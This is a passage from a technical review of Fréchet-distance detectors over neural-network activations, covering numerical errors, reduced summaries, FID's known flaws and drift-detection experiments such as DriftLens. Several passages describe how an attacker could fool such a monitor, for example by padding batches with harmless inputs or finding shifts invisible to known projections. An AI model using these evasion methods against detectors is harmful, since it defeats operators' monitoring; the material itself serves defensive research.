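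Mathiasen and Hvilshøj measured this kind of error by comparing a covariance with itself, where the correct trace is easy to calculate. In 32-bit arithmetic with eight samples, SciPy's routine missed the correct trace of 14,283 by 175. That error would put the squared distance, which should be 0, off by 350. With 256 samples, SciPy's error was 785 and the small-matrix method's was 0.03, a difference they attribute to the smaller matrix. SciPy's errors were negligible in 64-bit arithmetic, its default.

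The safest fix is therefore to use 64-bit numbers and a routine for symmetric matrices, which always returns real eigenvalues. Lee and Kim do this for every square root. It doubles the memory but does not change the quantity being calculated. The routine can be applied directly to the small matrix CᵀS₁C, which is already symmetric.

Other repairs do change the value:

- Discarding imaginary parts, or setting negative eigenvalues to zero, removes only some of the rounding errors. Zeros that came out positive stay in the sum, so the distance tends to be too low and can even be negative.
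- Adding a small constant ε to the diagonals of both covariance matrices, the usual remedy for singular matrices, lowers the distance for small batches. In a direction where the reference variance is 1 and the batch variance is 0, the contribution falls from 1 to (√(1 + ε) − √ε)², which is 0.998 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Over 3,997 such directions, the total falls by 8, as much as the standard deviation of the benign scores in the earlier example with 100 inputs. With ε = 0.001 it falls by 245.
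- Approximating the square root by repeated matrix multiplication suits graphics processors. *Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space* (2020) uses an iterative calculation during training. The widely used Newton–Schulz iteration approaches the correct roots from below, so stopping early makes the distance too high.

These effects matter less if calibration and detection use exactly the same code. But software that adds ε only after a first attempt fails shifts the scores of some batches and not others.

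### Smaller summaries and what they miss

If full covariances are impractical, a designer can keep less information about each activation. The design in *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* instead takes activations from a smaller surrogate model. The table gives approximate computing requirements for d = 4,096 and 32-bit numbers.

| What the detector keeps | Memory for the reference | Operations per input | Example of a change it misses |
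|---|---|---|---|
| Full mean and covariance | 67 MB | 17 million | Any change that leaves both the same |
| 50 principal components | 0.8 MB | 0.2 million | A shift in a low-variance direction |
| 50 random directions | 0.8 MB | 0.2 million | A shift perpendicular to all 50 |
| Each neuron's mean and variance | 0.03 MB | Under 0.01 million | A change in correlations |
| 1,000 one-dimensional slices | 16 MB, plus the projected reference inputs | 4 million | A shift perpendicular to all 1,000 |

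Principal components are the perpendicular directions in which the reference activations vary most. For the earlier neurons A and B, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the first component is A. If the detector keeps only that component, an attack that shifts B by 5, or fifty standard deviations, adds 25 to the full squared distance but doesn't change the reduced one. The detector can guard against this with little extra computation by recording the squared length of the part of each activation's deviation from the reference mean that the projection removes. In this example, the average squared length rises from 0.01 to 25.01.

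Lee and Kim show that the distance after projection is never larger than the original. For one protein generator, reducing the features from 1,536 dimensions to 32 lowered the squared distance from 3.40 million to 2.87 million, so most of it remained. But the components were computed from the real and generated proteins together, which made the projection more likely to keep directions that separated the two. A monitor that computes its components from benign activations alone lacks this advantage.

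Random directions are chosen without regard to variance. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto 50 of them keeps on average 1.2% of a shift's squared length, whatever its direction. Any particular set still misses some shifts. In two dimensions, for example, if the only direction kept is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, a shift of (3, −3) projects to zero. An attacker who knows the directions could look for such a shift, so the operator should keep them secret.

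Diagonal covariances ignore correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9 in the reference set and −0.9 in the batch. The diagonal distance is 0, while the full squared distance is 2.26. However, small samples inflate the diagonal distance much less. With 100 inputs, 4,096 dimensions and an identity covariance, its expected excess is about 61, compared with 6,950 for the full distance.

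Comparing samples along one-dimensional projections avoids covariance matrices. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) project two equally large samples onto a random direction, sort each set of projected values and average the squared differences between values of equal rank. Pairing by rank is the optimal transport plan in one dimension, so the result is the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the projected samples, with no Gaussian assumption. They average this distance over many directions, finding 100 to 1,000 sufficient for scoring images, and multiply the average by 3d to bring it close to FID. On a Google TPU, their score at the recommended 5,000 images was more than 100 times faster to compute than FID and needed less than a tenth of the memory.

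Slices are also poor at detecting a change of spread in a single direction. Suppose one neuron's standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1 while the other 4,095 stay at 1. This adds 0.81 to the squared Fréchet distance. A random direction mixes the neuron with thousands of others, so the spread of each slice barely changes. For Gaussian activations, the score of Berthet and colleagues would be about 0.0005, even with unlimited inputs and directions. Shifting the neuron's mean by 0.9 instead would also add 0.81 to the squared distance, but their score would be about 2.4.

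### What a live monitor has to store

A live monitor must update the batch statistics as inputs arrive. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, had a similar task when they trained image generators to minimize the Fréchet distance, and they tried two methods. One keeps a queue of recent activations and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The other keeps only a running mean m and a running matrix M, the average of each activation multiplied by its own transpose:

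m ← βm + (1 − β)m_new

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_new

Here m_new and M_new are the averages over the newest inputs, and β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the influence of old inputs fades. The covariance is M − mmᵀ.

A longer memory reduces sampling error but responds more slowly to change. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the queue from 50,000 to 500,000 images raised the FID from 0.89 to 1.22, because the oldest images no longer represented the current generator. In a monitor, a long memory mixes an attack with earlier benign traffic. If β = 0.99 and the monitor updates after every input, an input's weight halves every 69 inputs, and the running mean is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 inputs. The operator should calibrate the threshold with the same β.

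Running averages take less memory than a queue only when the window holds more inputs than the layer has dimensions. For Yang and colleagues' 2,048-dimensional Inception features, a queue of 50,000 activation vectors takes 410 MB, while the running-average matrix M takes 17 MB. For a monitor that looks at a user's last 100 inputs in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the queue takes 1.6 MB and M takes 67 MB. The queue also keeps the individual activations, which are required for the small-matrix shortcut.

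Computing the covariance as M − mmᵀ can lose a small variance to rounding. If a neuron has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 0.1, its diagonal entry in M should be 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the variance of 0.01 may come out as 0. Subtracting the reference mean from every activation before updating M leaves the covariance unchanged and largely avoids this error, as long as the batch mean stays close to the reference mean.

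Class-conditioned distances multiply the storage, because each class needs its own reference mean and covariance. With 1,000 classes and d = 4,096, the covariances take 67 GB per layer. If a class has only 500 reference inputs, storing their activations takes 8 MB, compared with 67 MB for the covariance matrix. *The Bures Metric for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives a formula for computing the covariance term from two lists of activations, using only dot products between activations and no d-by-d matrix. The monitor also stores a queue for each account. A queue of 32 queries takes 0.5 MB per layer, so 100,000 active accounts would need about 52 GB per layer.

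## What a decade of scoring image generators shows

Much of what researchers know about the Fréchet distance on real activations comes from its use as a score for image generators. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was introduced in 2017, and critics have documented its faults ever since. Some of these faults don't matter for security, because a detector's scores don't need to match human judgments of which images look realistic. But like FID, a detector depends on the network that supplies the activations, the software that prepares the inputs, and the mean and covariance.

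### The first tests of sensitivity

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare training methods for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The usual score at the time, the Inception Score, did not use real images. To compute FID, a researcher runs real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the two sets of 2,048-dimensional activations, and lower is better.

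Heusel and colleagues kept only the first two moments, the mean and covariance, for practical reasons. They assumed a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least information beyond those two moments. This makes it a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that activations are Gaussian.

To test the score, they computed reference statistics from all the images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They then drew 50,000 images from the same collection and damaged them in six ways, at three strengths each:

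- mixing in random noise, with a weight of 25%, 50% or 75%
- blurring
- covering parts of the image with five black rectangles
- twisting part of the image into a swirl
- turning 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white
- replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs

FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. This is encouraging for anomaly detection because the distance increased for six very different changes without any training on them. The last test is the closest to attacks hidden in ordinary traffic, but its smallest share of foreign images was 25%, and photographs of arbitrary objects differ from faces much more obviously than a disguised attack differs from a normal request. The experiments also did not measure a false positive rate, so they show that the distance grows with damage but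 not how little damage a detector could catch.

FID did less well in tests with fewer images. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID needed more than 2,000 images to clearly separate generated images from real ones, while two other measures needed fewer. FID was also higher between two sets of non-dog photographs than between dogs and non-dogs, probably because the small-sample bias is larger for more varied images.

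### Image features are not Gaussian

FID compares the activations that Inception's final layer uses to separate 1,000 classes. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) therefore expected those activations to form at least 1,000 clusters, whereas a Gaussian has only one. For 30,000 photographs from COCO, a two-dimensional plot of the activations showed several clusters, and three standard statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution with p-values of practically zero.

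With 30,000 images, even a trivial departure from a Gaussian can produce a tiny p-value, so the size of the departure matters more. Mardia's kurtosis test uses the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) reports a result 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for a Gaussian. By the test's formula, this implies that the squared Mahalanobis distances of individual photographs have a standard deviation of about 800, compared with 64 for a Gaussian of the same dimension. The mean squared distance is 2,048 in both cases.

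This large departure affects any detector that takes its threshold from Gaussian theory. A rule that flags inputs more than three standard deviations above the average would set the limit at 2,240 and probably flag many ordinary photographs. Calibrating the threshold on benign data avoids this problem. Changing the network did not help in the one case tested, where activations from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, failed the same tests.

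The argument about clusters applies directly to a detector that monitors an image classifier's late layers. Class-conditioned distances should help, because they compare activations within one class. Language models have no fixed classes, but activations from prompts in different languages or on different topics could also form clusters.

### Scores that improved as images got worse

Jayasumana and colleagues generated images with Muse, a text-to-image model that refines images in steps, and compared the full process with a shortened one. Three people rated each pair of images for 1,633 prompts, and the full process won 92.5% of the comparisons. Yet the full process had an FID of 21.40 and the shortened one 18.42, although a lower FID is supposed to mean better images. This comparison covered one pair of settings from one model, but every shortened version they tried had a better FID than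 the full process.

A detector doesn't need to agree with human raters, so a second experiment, in which Jayasumana and colleagues damaged the images directly, is more relevant. They used VQGAN, a network that compresses images, to convert Muse's pictures into codes, then replaced some codes with random ones and converted the result back into pictures. Replacing a fifth of the codes visibly damaged the pictures, but FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02.

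The distance could fall because the undamaged pictures already differed from the reference photographs, so damage could move their mean and covariance closer. Benign traffic may also differ from the reference set, for example when the reference comes from training data. An attack could then lower the distance, which is another reason to flag unusually low scores as well as high ones.

Jayasumana and colleagues also damaged the COCO photographs in this way and compared them with the originals. FID again fell over the first few levels of damage. The originals are at distance zero from themselves, so the fall must have started from a set that already differed from them. A detector could still have noticed this damage, but the distance would have been a poor measure of its severity. The steady rise that Heusel and colleagues found with noise and blur therefore does not occur with every kind of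 damage.

### Replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD

As a replacement, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP activations and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The similarity of two images with activations x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 10

The squared MMD is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average between two generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. CMMD is this value multiplied by 1,000. The averages leave out each image's similarity to itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, so two samples from the same distribution score zero on average at any sample size.

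CMMD matched the raters' judgments of Muse, scoring 0.721 for the full process and 0.951 for the shortened one. It also rose as the damage to the codes increased. For a Stable Diffusion model, CMMD gave consistent values with small sets of images, while FID needed more than 20,000 images. With 30,000 images, computing the MMD took 71 milliseconds and computing the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds.

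These results do not show that MMD is the better distance, because CMMD also changes the network. Jayasumana and colleagues do not report a Fréchet distance on CLIP activations, but they do report the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an older score that applies a version of MMD to Inception activations. Like FID, KID also gave the worse Muse images the better score. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison, in which the Fréchet distance and the KID-style distance ranked generators almost identically whichever network supplied the activations. For the generators in common use, the choice of network seems to matter more than the Gaussian assumption. This conclusion does not cover an attacker who deliberately matches the mean and covariance.

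CMMD is also less sensitive to the shape of a distribution than its theory suggests. In principle, its similarity formula can distinguish any two distributions. But CLIP activations are scaled to length 1, so ‖x − y‖² is at most 4 and every similarity lies between 0.98 and 1. Over such a narrow range the exponential is almost a straight line, and the squared MMD is close to

‖m₁ − m₂‖² / σ²

This is just the mean term divided by 100. Differences in the second moments get 200 times less weight than differences in the means, so a detector with these settings would largely miss changes in spread, which the Fréchet distance measures. A smaller σ, close to the typical distance between two activations, would give those changes more weight.

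### Rankings depend on the network

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, studied which parts of an image affect FID most. For generated portraits, these parts were usually outside the face, in areas that Inception associated with classes such as "seat belt" or "bow tie". ImageNet has no class for people or faces.

They then lowered FID without changing any image. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each class and selected generated images to match those counts. The table shows how much this reduced the squared Fréchet distance for two collections, computed from the activations of four networks.

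| Network that supplies the activations | Faces (FFHQ) | Cats (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet classes | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet classes | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The Fréchet distance fell sharply when computed with either ImageNet classifier but only slightly with other networks, which suggests that the images had hardly improved. Choosing 50,000 images from a pool of 250,000 to minimize FID directly lowered the score much further.

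An attacker could use the same trick, leaving the malicious inputs undisguised and filling the rest of the batch with harmless ones that pull its mean and covariance back towards the reference. They would need the reference statistics and access to the activations to minimize the distance directly, but only the model's predictions and a rough idea of normal traffic to match the usual mix of classes. The class-conditioned distance is a partial defence, because the activations within a class can be abnormal even when the mix of classes is normal.

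Stein and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement on a much larger scale, asking more than 1,000 people for a total of 207,000 judgements about whether images from 41 generators were real or fake. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, resolved the discrepancy. SwAV and CLIP, which had been proposed earlier as replacements, worked less well.

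Changing the network can turn the best score into the worst. In *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the lowest FID of the methods compared and the highest Fréchet distance on CLIP activations.

A detector needs activations that change when an attack occurs, and the only way to find them is to test layers on benign and malicious inputs. DINOv2's agreement with human judgments is therefore no reason to build a detector on it. The same set of attacks may be easy to detect at one layer and undetectable at another, so a detection rate measured at one layer is little guide to the rate at the next.

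### Resizing and compression shift the score

Software has to shrink large images to 299 × 299 pixels before Inception can process them. Good resizing software first blurs the image in proportion to the reduction, because fine detail otherwise turns into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the resizing functions in two widely used FID programs skipped this blurring. They resized the same real photographs of faces with different functions and measured each set's Fréchet distance from the set resized with PIL's bicubic function, which blurs correctly.

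| Resizing function | FID | KID × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 4.31 |
| Nearest pixel, no blurring | 7.43 | 7.54 |

Faces generated by StyleGAN2, a leading GAN at the time, scored 2.98 when correctly resized. Changing the software therefore shifted the score more than replacing real faces with generated ones. KID shifted too, so switching to MMD does not solve the problem.

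Compression had an even larger effect. Saving 256×256 face images as JPEGs at a common default quality raised FID from 0 to about 21, although the images looked almost the same. Compression can also lower FID. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches, mildly compressing the generated images improved their FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

The same applies to detectors. If an app starts compressing uploads differently, every batch of harmless photographs may trigger an alarm. If the reference photographs are compressed, an attacker may be able to bring malicious images closer to them by compressing the malicious images too. An operator should use the same software for the reference set and live inputs, and recalibrate the detector whenever that software changes. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) warns that scores can vary dramatically even between versions of one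 library.

Poor resizing can distort FID even when the same software processes both sets of images. Resizing both real and generated faces with the nearest-pixel method lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 2.98 to 2.68, hiding some of the difference between them. Parmar and colleagues also cite scaling attacks, in which careless resizing turns an innocent-looking picture into a completely different one. For language models, a new system prompt or message template could plausibly shift activations in a similar way.

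### Practice in 2025 and 2026

FID is still widely used despite these criticisms. *CADMA* (2026) describes it as the dominant benchmark in image generation, and Berthet and colleagues call it the de facto standard. Some papers now report a second score as well, such as CMMD in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). *CADMA* points out that neither score shows whether a generator's images became more realistic or more varied, and a detector's alarm is similarly hard to interpret.

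Yang and colleagues report that the best image generators now have better FIDs than real photographs held out for validation, although people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones. Chen's noise images also scored better than real photographs, so a low distance does not prove that a batch is benign. Yang and colleagues propose averaging normalized Fréchet distances over six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. Monitoring several layers or networks would likewise make a detector harder to fool, but each distance would still depend only on the means and covariances of the activations.

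*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, and that the newer CLIP and DINO networks share this weakness. An attack that changes a classifier's answer must change some of its late activations, so the weakness matters little for detecting such attacks. It matters more for detecting strange inputs whose predicted class stays the same. The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (2025) uses wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different scales, instead of a trained network. *APEX* (2026) notes that this distance still relies on the Gaussian assumption.

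*AdvFD* (2026) extends the method that Yang and colleagues used to train generators on the Fréchet distance. It keeps the fixed networks and adds a component that changes along with the generator. An attacker with access to a detector's network and reference statistics could use such methods against it.

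## Experiments on drift and domain shift

Drift is a change in the inputs a model receives after deployment, such as the new topic that tweet classifiers faced when the COVID-19 pandemic began. An experimenter can create drift by mixing a known share of changed inputs into a batch, then count how often the Fréchet distance computed from the monitored model's own activations crosses a threshold. This gives a false positive rate and a detection rate for each amount of change. These experiments are much closer to what a detector does than scoring image generators is, because scoring requires no decision about whether to raise an alarm and usually uses activations from a network unrelated to the system under test.

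The Fréchet distance measures whether the data changed, but not whether the model became less accurate or whether someone attacked it. A classifier that sorts customer messages will start to make mistakes if the company changes its definition of a complaint, even though the messages and their activations are the same as before. When a photo app becomes popular in a new country, the activations may shift without any loss of accuracy.

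### How DriftLens works

DriftLens monitors classifiers of text, images and audio, and needs no correct labels for new data. It comes from *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025), a journal article whose 2024 preprint includes appendices with further experiments. An offline phase prepares the reference and the thresholds:

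1. Run the classifier's training data through it, and record each input's activation at a late layer along with the class the classifier predicts.
2. Find the principal components of these activations. The usual setting keeps 150 components for the whole set and 75 for each predicted class.
3. Store the mean and covariance of the reduced activations, once for the whole set and once for each class.
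4. Draw 10,000 random windows from the classifier's test data, each as large as the windows the monitor will process later. Compute the squared Fréchet distance of each window from the stored reference.
5. Discard the largest 1% of these distances and use the largest remaining one as the threshold. Each class gets its own threshold in the same way.

In the online phase, DriftLens divides incoming data into fixed-size windows, projects their activations onto the stored components and computes the same distances. It uses the whole-batch distance to decide whether a window has drifted and the per-label distances to identify the classes most affected. The patent's class-conditioned rule, by contrast, treats queries as malicious only when both kinds of distance are high.

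The projection makes small windows usable. Many of the classifiers tested have 768-dimensional activations, so a small window would have no variance in many directions. With 150 components, a window of 250 inputs is enough for the whole-batch distance, but not for the per-label distances if there are many classes. With nine classes, for example, a window of 250 pictures has about 28 per class, far fewer than the 75 components. Greco and colleagues suggest setting the number of components to the window size divided by the number of classes, which would give 28 here.

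DriftLens also has an optional step that helps identify the inputs behind an alarm. It clusters the activations in a drifted window and displays the inputs nearest to each cluster's centre. In one test, a classifier trained without pictures of the sea labelled many of them as glaciers. Among the pictures with that label, DriftLens found one cluster of glaciers and one of seascapes.

Greco and colleagues measured how well the clusters separated old from new inputs by calculating purity, the share of inputs that belong to the majority kind in their cluster. Purity ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. These values are hard to interpret without a baseline, because purity can be high even when all inputs are in one cluster. For example, if a quarter of the pictures labelled "glacier" show the sea, putting them all in one cluster gives a purity of 0.75.

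### How much drift it detected

Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a change. In 13 of them, the change was a category or subtopic missing from the training data, such as trucks or the digits 8 and 9. The others were subtler:

- A classifier of short biographies trained on female nurses and on men in five other occupations, then received male nurses and women in the other occupations.
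- A classifier that identifies gender from faces received faces from East Asian and Southeast Asian groups, which were missing from its training data.
- A classifier that identifies gender from voices trained on American and British accents, then received Australian, Canadian and Scottish ones.
- An image classifier received pictures with a blurred patch.

For each combination, they built windows in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the inputs came from the changed data. In the blur test, the percentage was instead the share of pixels blurred in every picture. They tested 100 windows of each kind and repeated the procedure five times. The windows contained 250 to 1,000 inputs for smaller datasets and 500 to 2,000 for larger ones.

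The table shows seven combinations with 1,000 inputs per window. BERT is a language model, ViT and VGG16 are image networks, and Wav2Vec is a speech network. The last two columns show results for a test based on MMD.

| Data and classifier | DriftLens, false positive rate | DriftLens, detection at 5% / 10% drift | MMD, false positive rate | MMD, detection at 5% / 10% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
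| News articles, BERT | 0% | 98% / 100% | 0% | 0% / 83% |
| Biographies, BERT | 2% | 96% / 100% | 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Landscapes and buildings, ViT | 4% | 75% / 100% | 0% | 1% / 97% |
| Animals and vehicles, VGG16 | 0% | 7% / 70% | 0% | 7% / 100% |
| Newsgroup posts, BERT | 16% | 78% / 100% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Faces, ViT | 0% | 4% / 19% | 85% | 95% / 99% |
| Voices, Wav2Vec | 7% | 19% / 38% | 100% | 100% / 100% |

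In one of the best results, 50 articles about science and technology among 950 about other subjects triggered an alarm in 98% of windows, with almost no false alarms. The biography results are perhaps more relevant to security, because the changed inputs belonged to familiar occupations and differed mainly in gender.

Faces and voices needed much larger windows. With 20% unfamiliar faces, the detection rate was 64% for windows of 500, 95% for 1,000 and 100% for 2,000. With 10% unfamiliar faces, the rate was only 48% for windows of 2,000. For voices, 20% drift produced detection rates of 42%, 85% and 99% at the same three window sizes.

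Even large windows did not always reveal small amounts of drift. When VGG16 classified handwritten digits and 10% of the digits in a window were unfamiliar, DriftLens detected drift in 86% of windows of 1,000 digits and in all windows of 2,000. At 5%, it detected none at either size. Halving the share of changed inputs cuts the mean term of the Fréchet distance to a quarter, so a fairly small change in that share can turn nearly certain detection into nearly certain failure.

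The choice of network mattered just as much. Greco and colleagues repeated the news test with two other language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. With 5% drift and windows of 500, DriftLens detected 83% of drifted windows from BERT's activations, 71% from DistilBERT's and 9% from RoBERTa's. The three models classified the original topics about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.97 or 0.98, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how easily drift can be detected from its activations.

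The threshold should produce false alarms on about 1% of clean windows, but the rate reached 16% for newsgroup posts and voices. For voices, it rose from 3% with windows of 500 to 7% with 1,000 and 16% with 2,000. The likely reason is a small difference between the test data used to set the threshold and the clean data that arrived later. Larger windows have less sampling noise, so the threshold is tighter and even a harmless difference can trigger an alarm.

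A small reference set can also cause false alarms. When Greco and colleagues discarded a fifth of the roughly 5,850 reference pictures of animals and vehicles, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 28%. Discarding four-fifths of the almost 60,000 reference articles raised the rate only from 1% to 3%. Varying the number of principal components from 50 to 250 made little difference in either case.

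### Whether the distance follows the severity of drift

The journal article also claims a correlation of at least 0.85 between the distance and the actual amount of drift. Greco and colleagues measured this on streams of 100 windows with 1,000 inputs each, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings instead of the values themselves. They simulated three patterns and averaged the results over all 17 combinations:

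| Pattern | Share of changed inputs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0% for 50 windows, then 40% | 0.88 |
| Incremental | 0% for 50 windows, then 20%, rising by one percentage point per window | 0.99 |
| Periodic | Alternates between 0% and 40% every 20 windows | 0.85 |

In the periodic stream, 60 windows have no drift and 40 have the same amount, so the true drift takes only two values while the distances all differ. Spearman's coefficient therefore can't exceed 0.85, even if every drifted window has a larger distance than every clean one. The lowest figure is close to this maximum, so DriftLens separated drifted windows from clean ones almost perfectly.

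The same calculation gives maximum values of 0.87 for the sudden pattern and 0.94 for the incremental one, both lower than the averages in the table. Either the streams or the calculation must have differed from the description, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Only the incremental pattern tests whether the distance increases with severity, because the other two have just one level of drift. It starts at 20% drift, which DriftLens usually detects with windows of this size. The results provide little evidence about whether the distance can distinguish 2% drift from 5%, which would matter more to an operator looking for rare attacks.

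### Comparison with other batch tests

Greco and colleagues compared DriftLens with four tests from Alibi Detect, an open-source library. One is the MMD test in the table of detection rates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples one neuron at a time. It calculates the share of each sample's values below every possible level, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. The Cramér–von Mises test combines the squared differences at all levels instead of using only the largest. The fourth test, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates how much the two probability densities differ.

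They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean windows and its average accuracy on drifted ones, so a detector that flags everything scores 0. DriftLens scored highest in 15 of the 17 combinations, and MMD in the other two. On blurred pictures, both caught every drifted window, but DriftLens also flagged 5% to 8% of clean ones. On pictures of trucks processed by VGG16, MMD detected moderate drift more often than DriftLens did, as the table of detection rates shows.

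DriftLens also scored lower than another detector at some window sizes in combinations where it had the best overall score. With 500 faces per window, it scored 0.40 and MMD scored 0.71. MMD flagged a quarter of the clean windows and DriftLens flagged none, so a security team might still prefer DriftLens. The score is a harmonic mean that gives false alarms and missed detections similar importance, which is unsuitable when attacks are rare.

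The detectors also set their thresholds differently, which is a larger problem for the comparison. The four competing detectors compared each window with training data and used the library's default significance level of 0.05. If clean windows had come from the same distribution as the training data, about 5% of them should have caused an alarm. For newsgroup posts and voices, MMD flagged every clean window at a window size of 1,000.

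MMD probably worked as intended in these cases, because a sensitive test can detect the difference between training data and new data that membership inference exploits. DriftLens also uses training data as its reference, but it sets its threshold with test data that the classifier did not train on, so the threshold allows for this difference. In the first four rows of the table, MMD instead raised almost no false alarms, so a lower threshold could have caught more drift with an acceptable false alarm rate.

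The results therefore combine the effects of the distance and the calibration. A fairer comparison would calibrate every test on the same 10,000 held-out windows. Without that comparison, the count of 15 out of 17 is better evidence for DriftLens's complete design than for choosing the Fréchet distance over MMD.

In a separate experiment, Greco and colleagues kept the calibration and the rest of DriftLens the same but replaced the Fréchet distance with four other measures that use only means and covariances. The next table shows the average scores over five combinations and two window sizes, 500 and 1,000. The last column excludes the newsgroup posts and is recalculated from the published scores.

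| Measure | Average score, all five | Average score without newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Nearly all of the gap between the Fréchet and Mahalanobis distances comes from the newsgroup posts, where the Mahalanobis distance flagged every clean window. Greco and colleagues suspect this happened because the reference set had very unequal numbers of posts per topic. The test windows had equal numbers, so the Mahalanobis distance may have flagged the different mix of topics, which is a real change in the data but rarely one that an operator wants an alarm about.

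On the pictures of landscapes and buildings, the Mahalanobis distance was better. With 5% seascapes in windows of 500, it caught 88% of drifted windows with no false positives, while the Fréchet distance caught 57% with a false positive rate of 4%. The seascapes may have differed from the other pictures mainly in low-variance directions, to which the Fréchet distance gives little weight. Since both distances use the same stored statistics, an operator could monitor both with hardly any extra computation.

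DriftLens was at least five times faster than the four other tests. Once the activations were available, it processed a window in at most 0.2 seconds on a laptop, even with 500,000 reference inputs. This speed comes more from the design than from the Fréchet distance. DriftLens reduces the activations to 150 dimensions and calculates its thresholds in advance, so its online phase never processes the reference inputs again. Without these steps, the Fréchet distance was much slower than MMD in Jayasumana and colleagues' comparison of image scores.

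To keep the slower tests within 30 seconds per window, Greco and colleagues limited MMD to about 14,000 reference inputs and LSDD to about 8,500. The chunk-based test by Tan and colleagues may be a better way to save time. In their simulations, it detected drift more reliably than a permutation test on the full window given the same computing time. Greco and colleagues did not compare DriftLens with this test, which would be a natural baseline with either MMD or the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance averages how far points move under the best transport plan, without squaring the distances.

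### Whether the model became less accurate

In DriftLens's tests, a window counts as drifted if it contains any changed inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. The classifier always mislabels inputs from a class it has never seen, but it may still label blurred pictures correctly. For a hospital that wants to use another hospital's model, the more practical question is how much accuracy the model will lose on its own patients.

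*Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that looks for breast cancer metastases in microscope slides of lymph nodes. Software divides the very large image of each slide into patches. The model learns only from labels for whole slides, and it gives each patch an attention score that determines how much the patch contributes to the diagnosis.

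Their measure, the Fréchet Domain Distance, takes the 64 patches with the highest attention scores in each slide and averages their activations into one vector. It then computes the squared Fréchet distance between the distributions of these vectors in two sets of slides.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained ten versions of the model on 770 slides from a public collection and tested them on 629 others from the same collection. They then applied the models to 302 slides from a hospital in another country. They divided these slides by type of lymph node procedure (161 and 141 slides) and by type of cancer (207 slides of ductal carcinoma and 68 of the rarer lobular carcinoma).

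For each model, they calculated the correlation between the distance from the original test slides and the loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. The table shows the average correlation over the ten models. Representation shift is an earlier measure that also compares hidden activations.

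| Measure | Activations or outputs used | Average correlation with loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 64 patches with the highest attention | 0.70 |
| Fréchet distance | Layer before the output | 0.61 |
| Fréchet distance | Average of all patches | 0.49 |
| Representation shift | 64 patches with the highest attention | 0.56 |
| Disagreement and uncertainty in an ensemble of models | Predicted probabilities | 0.45 |
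| Change in average confidence | Predicted probabilities | −0.29 |

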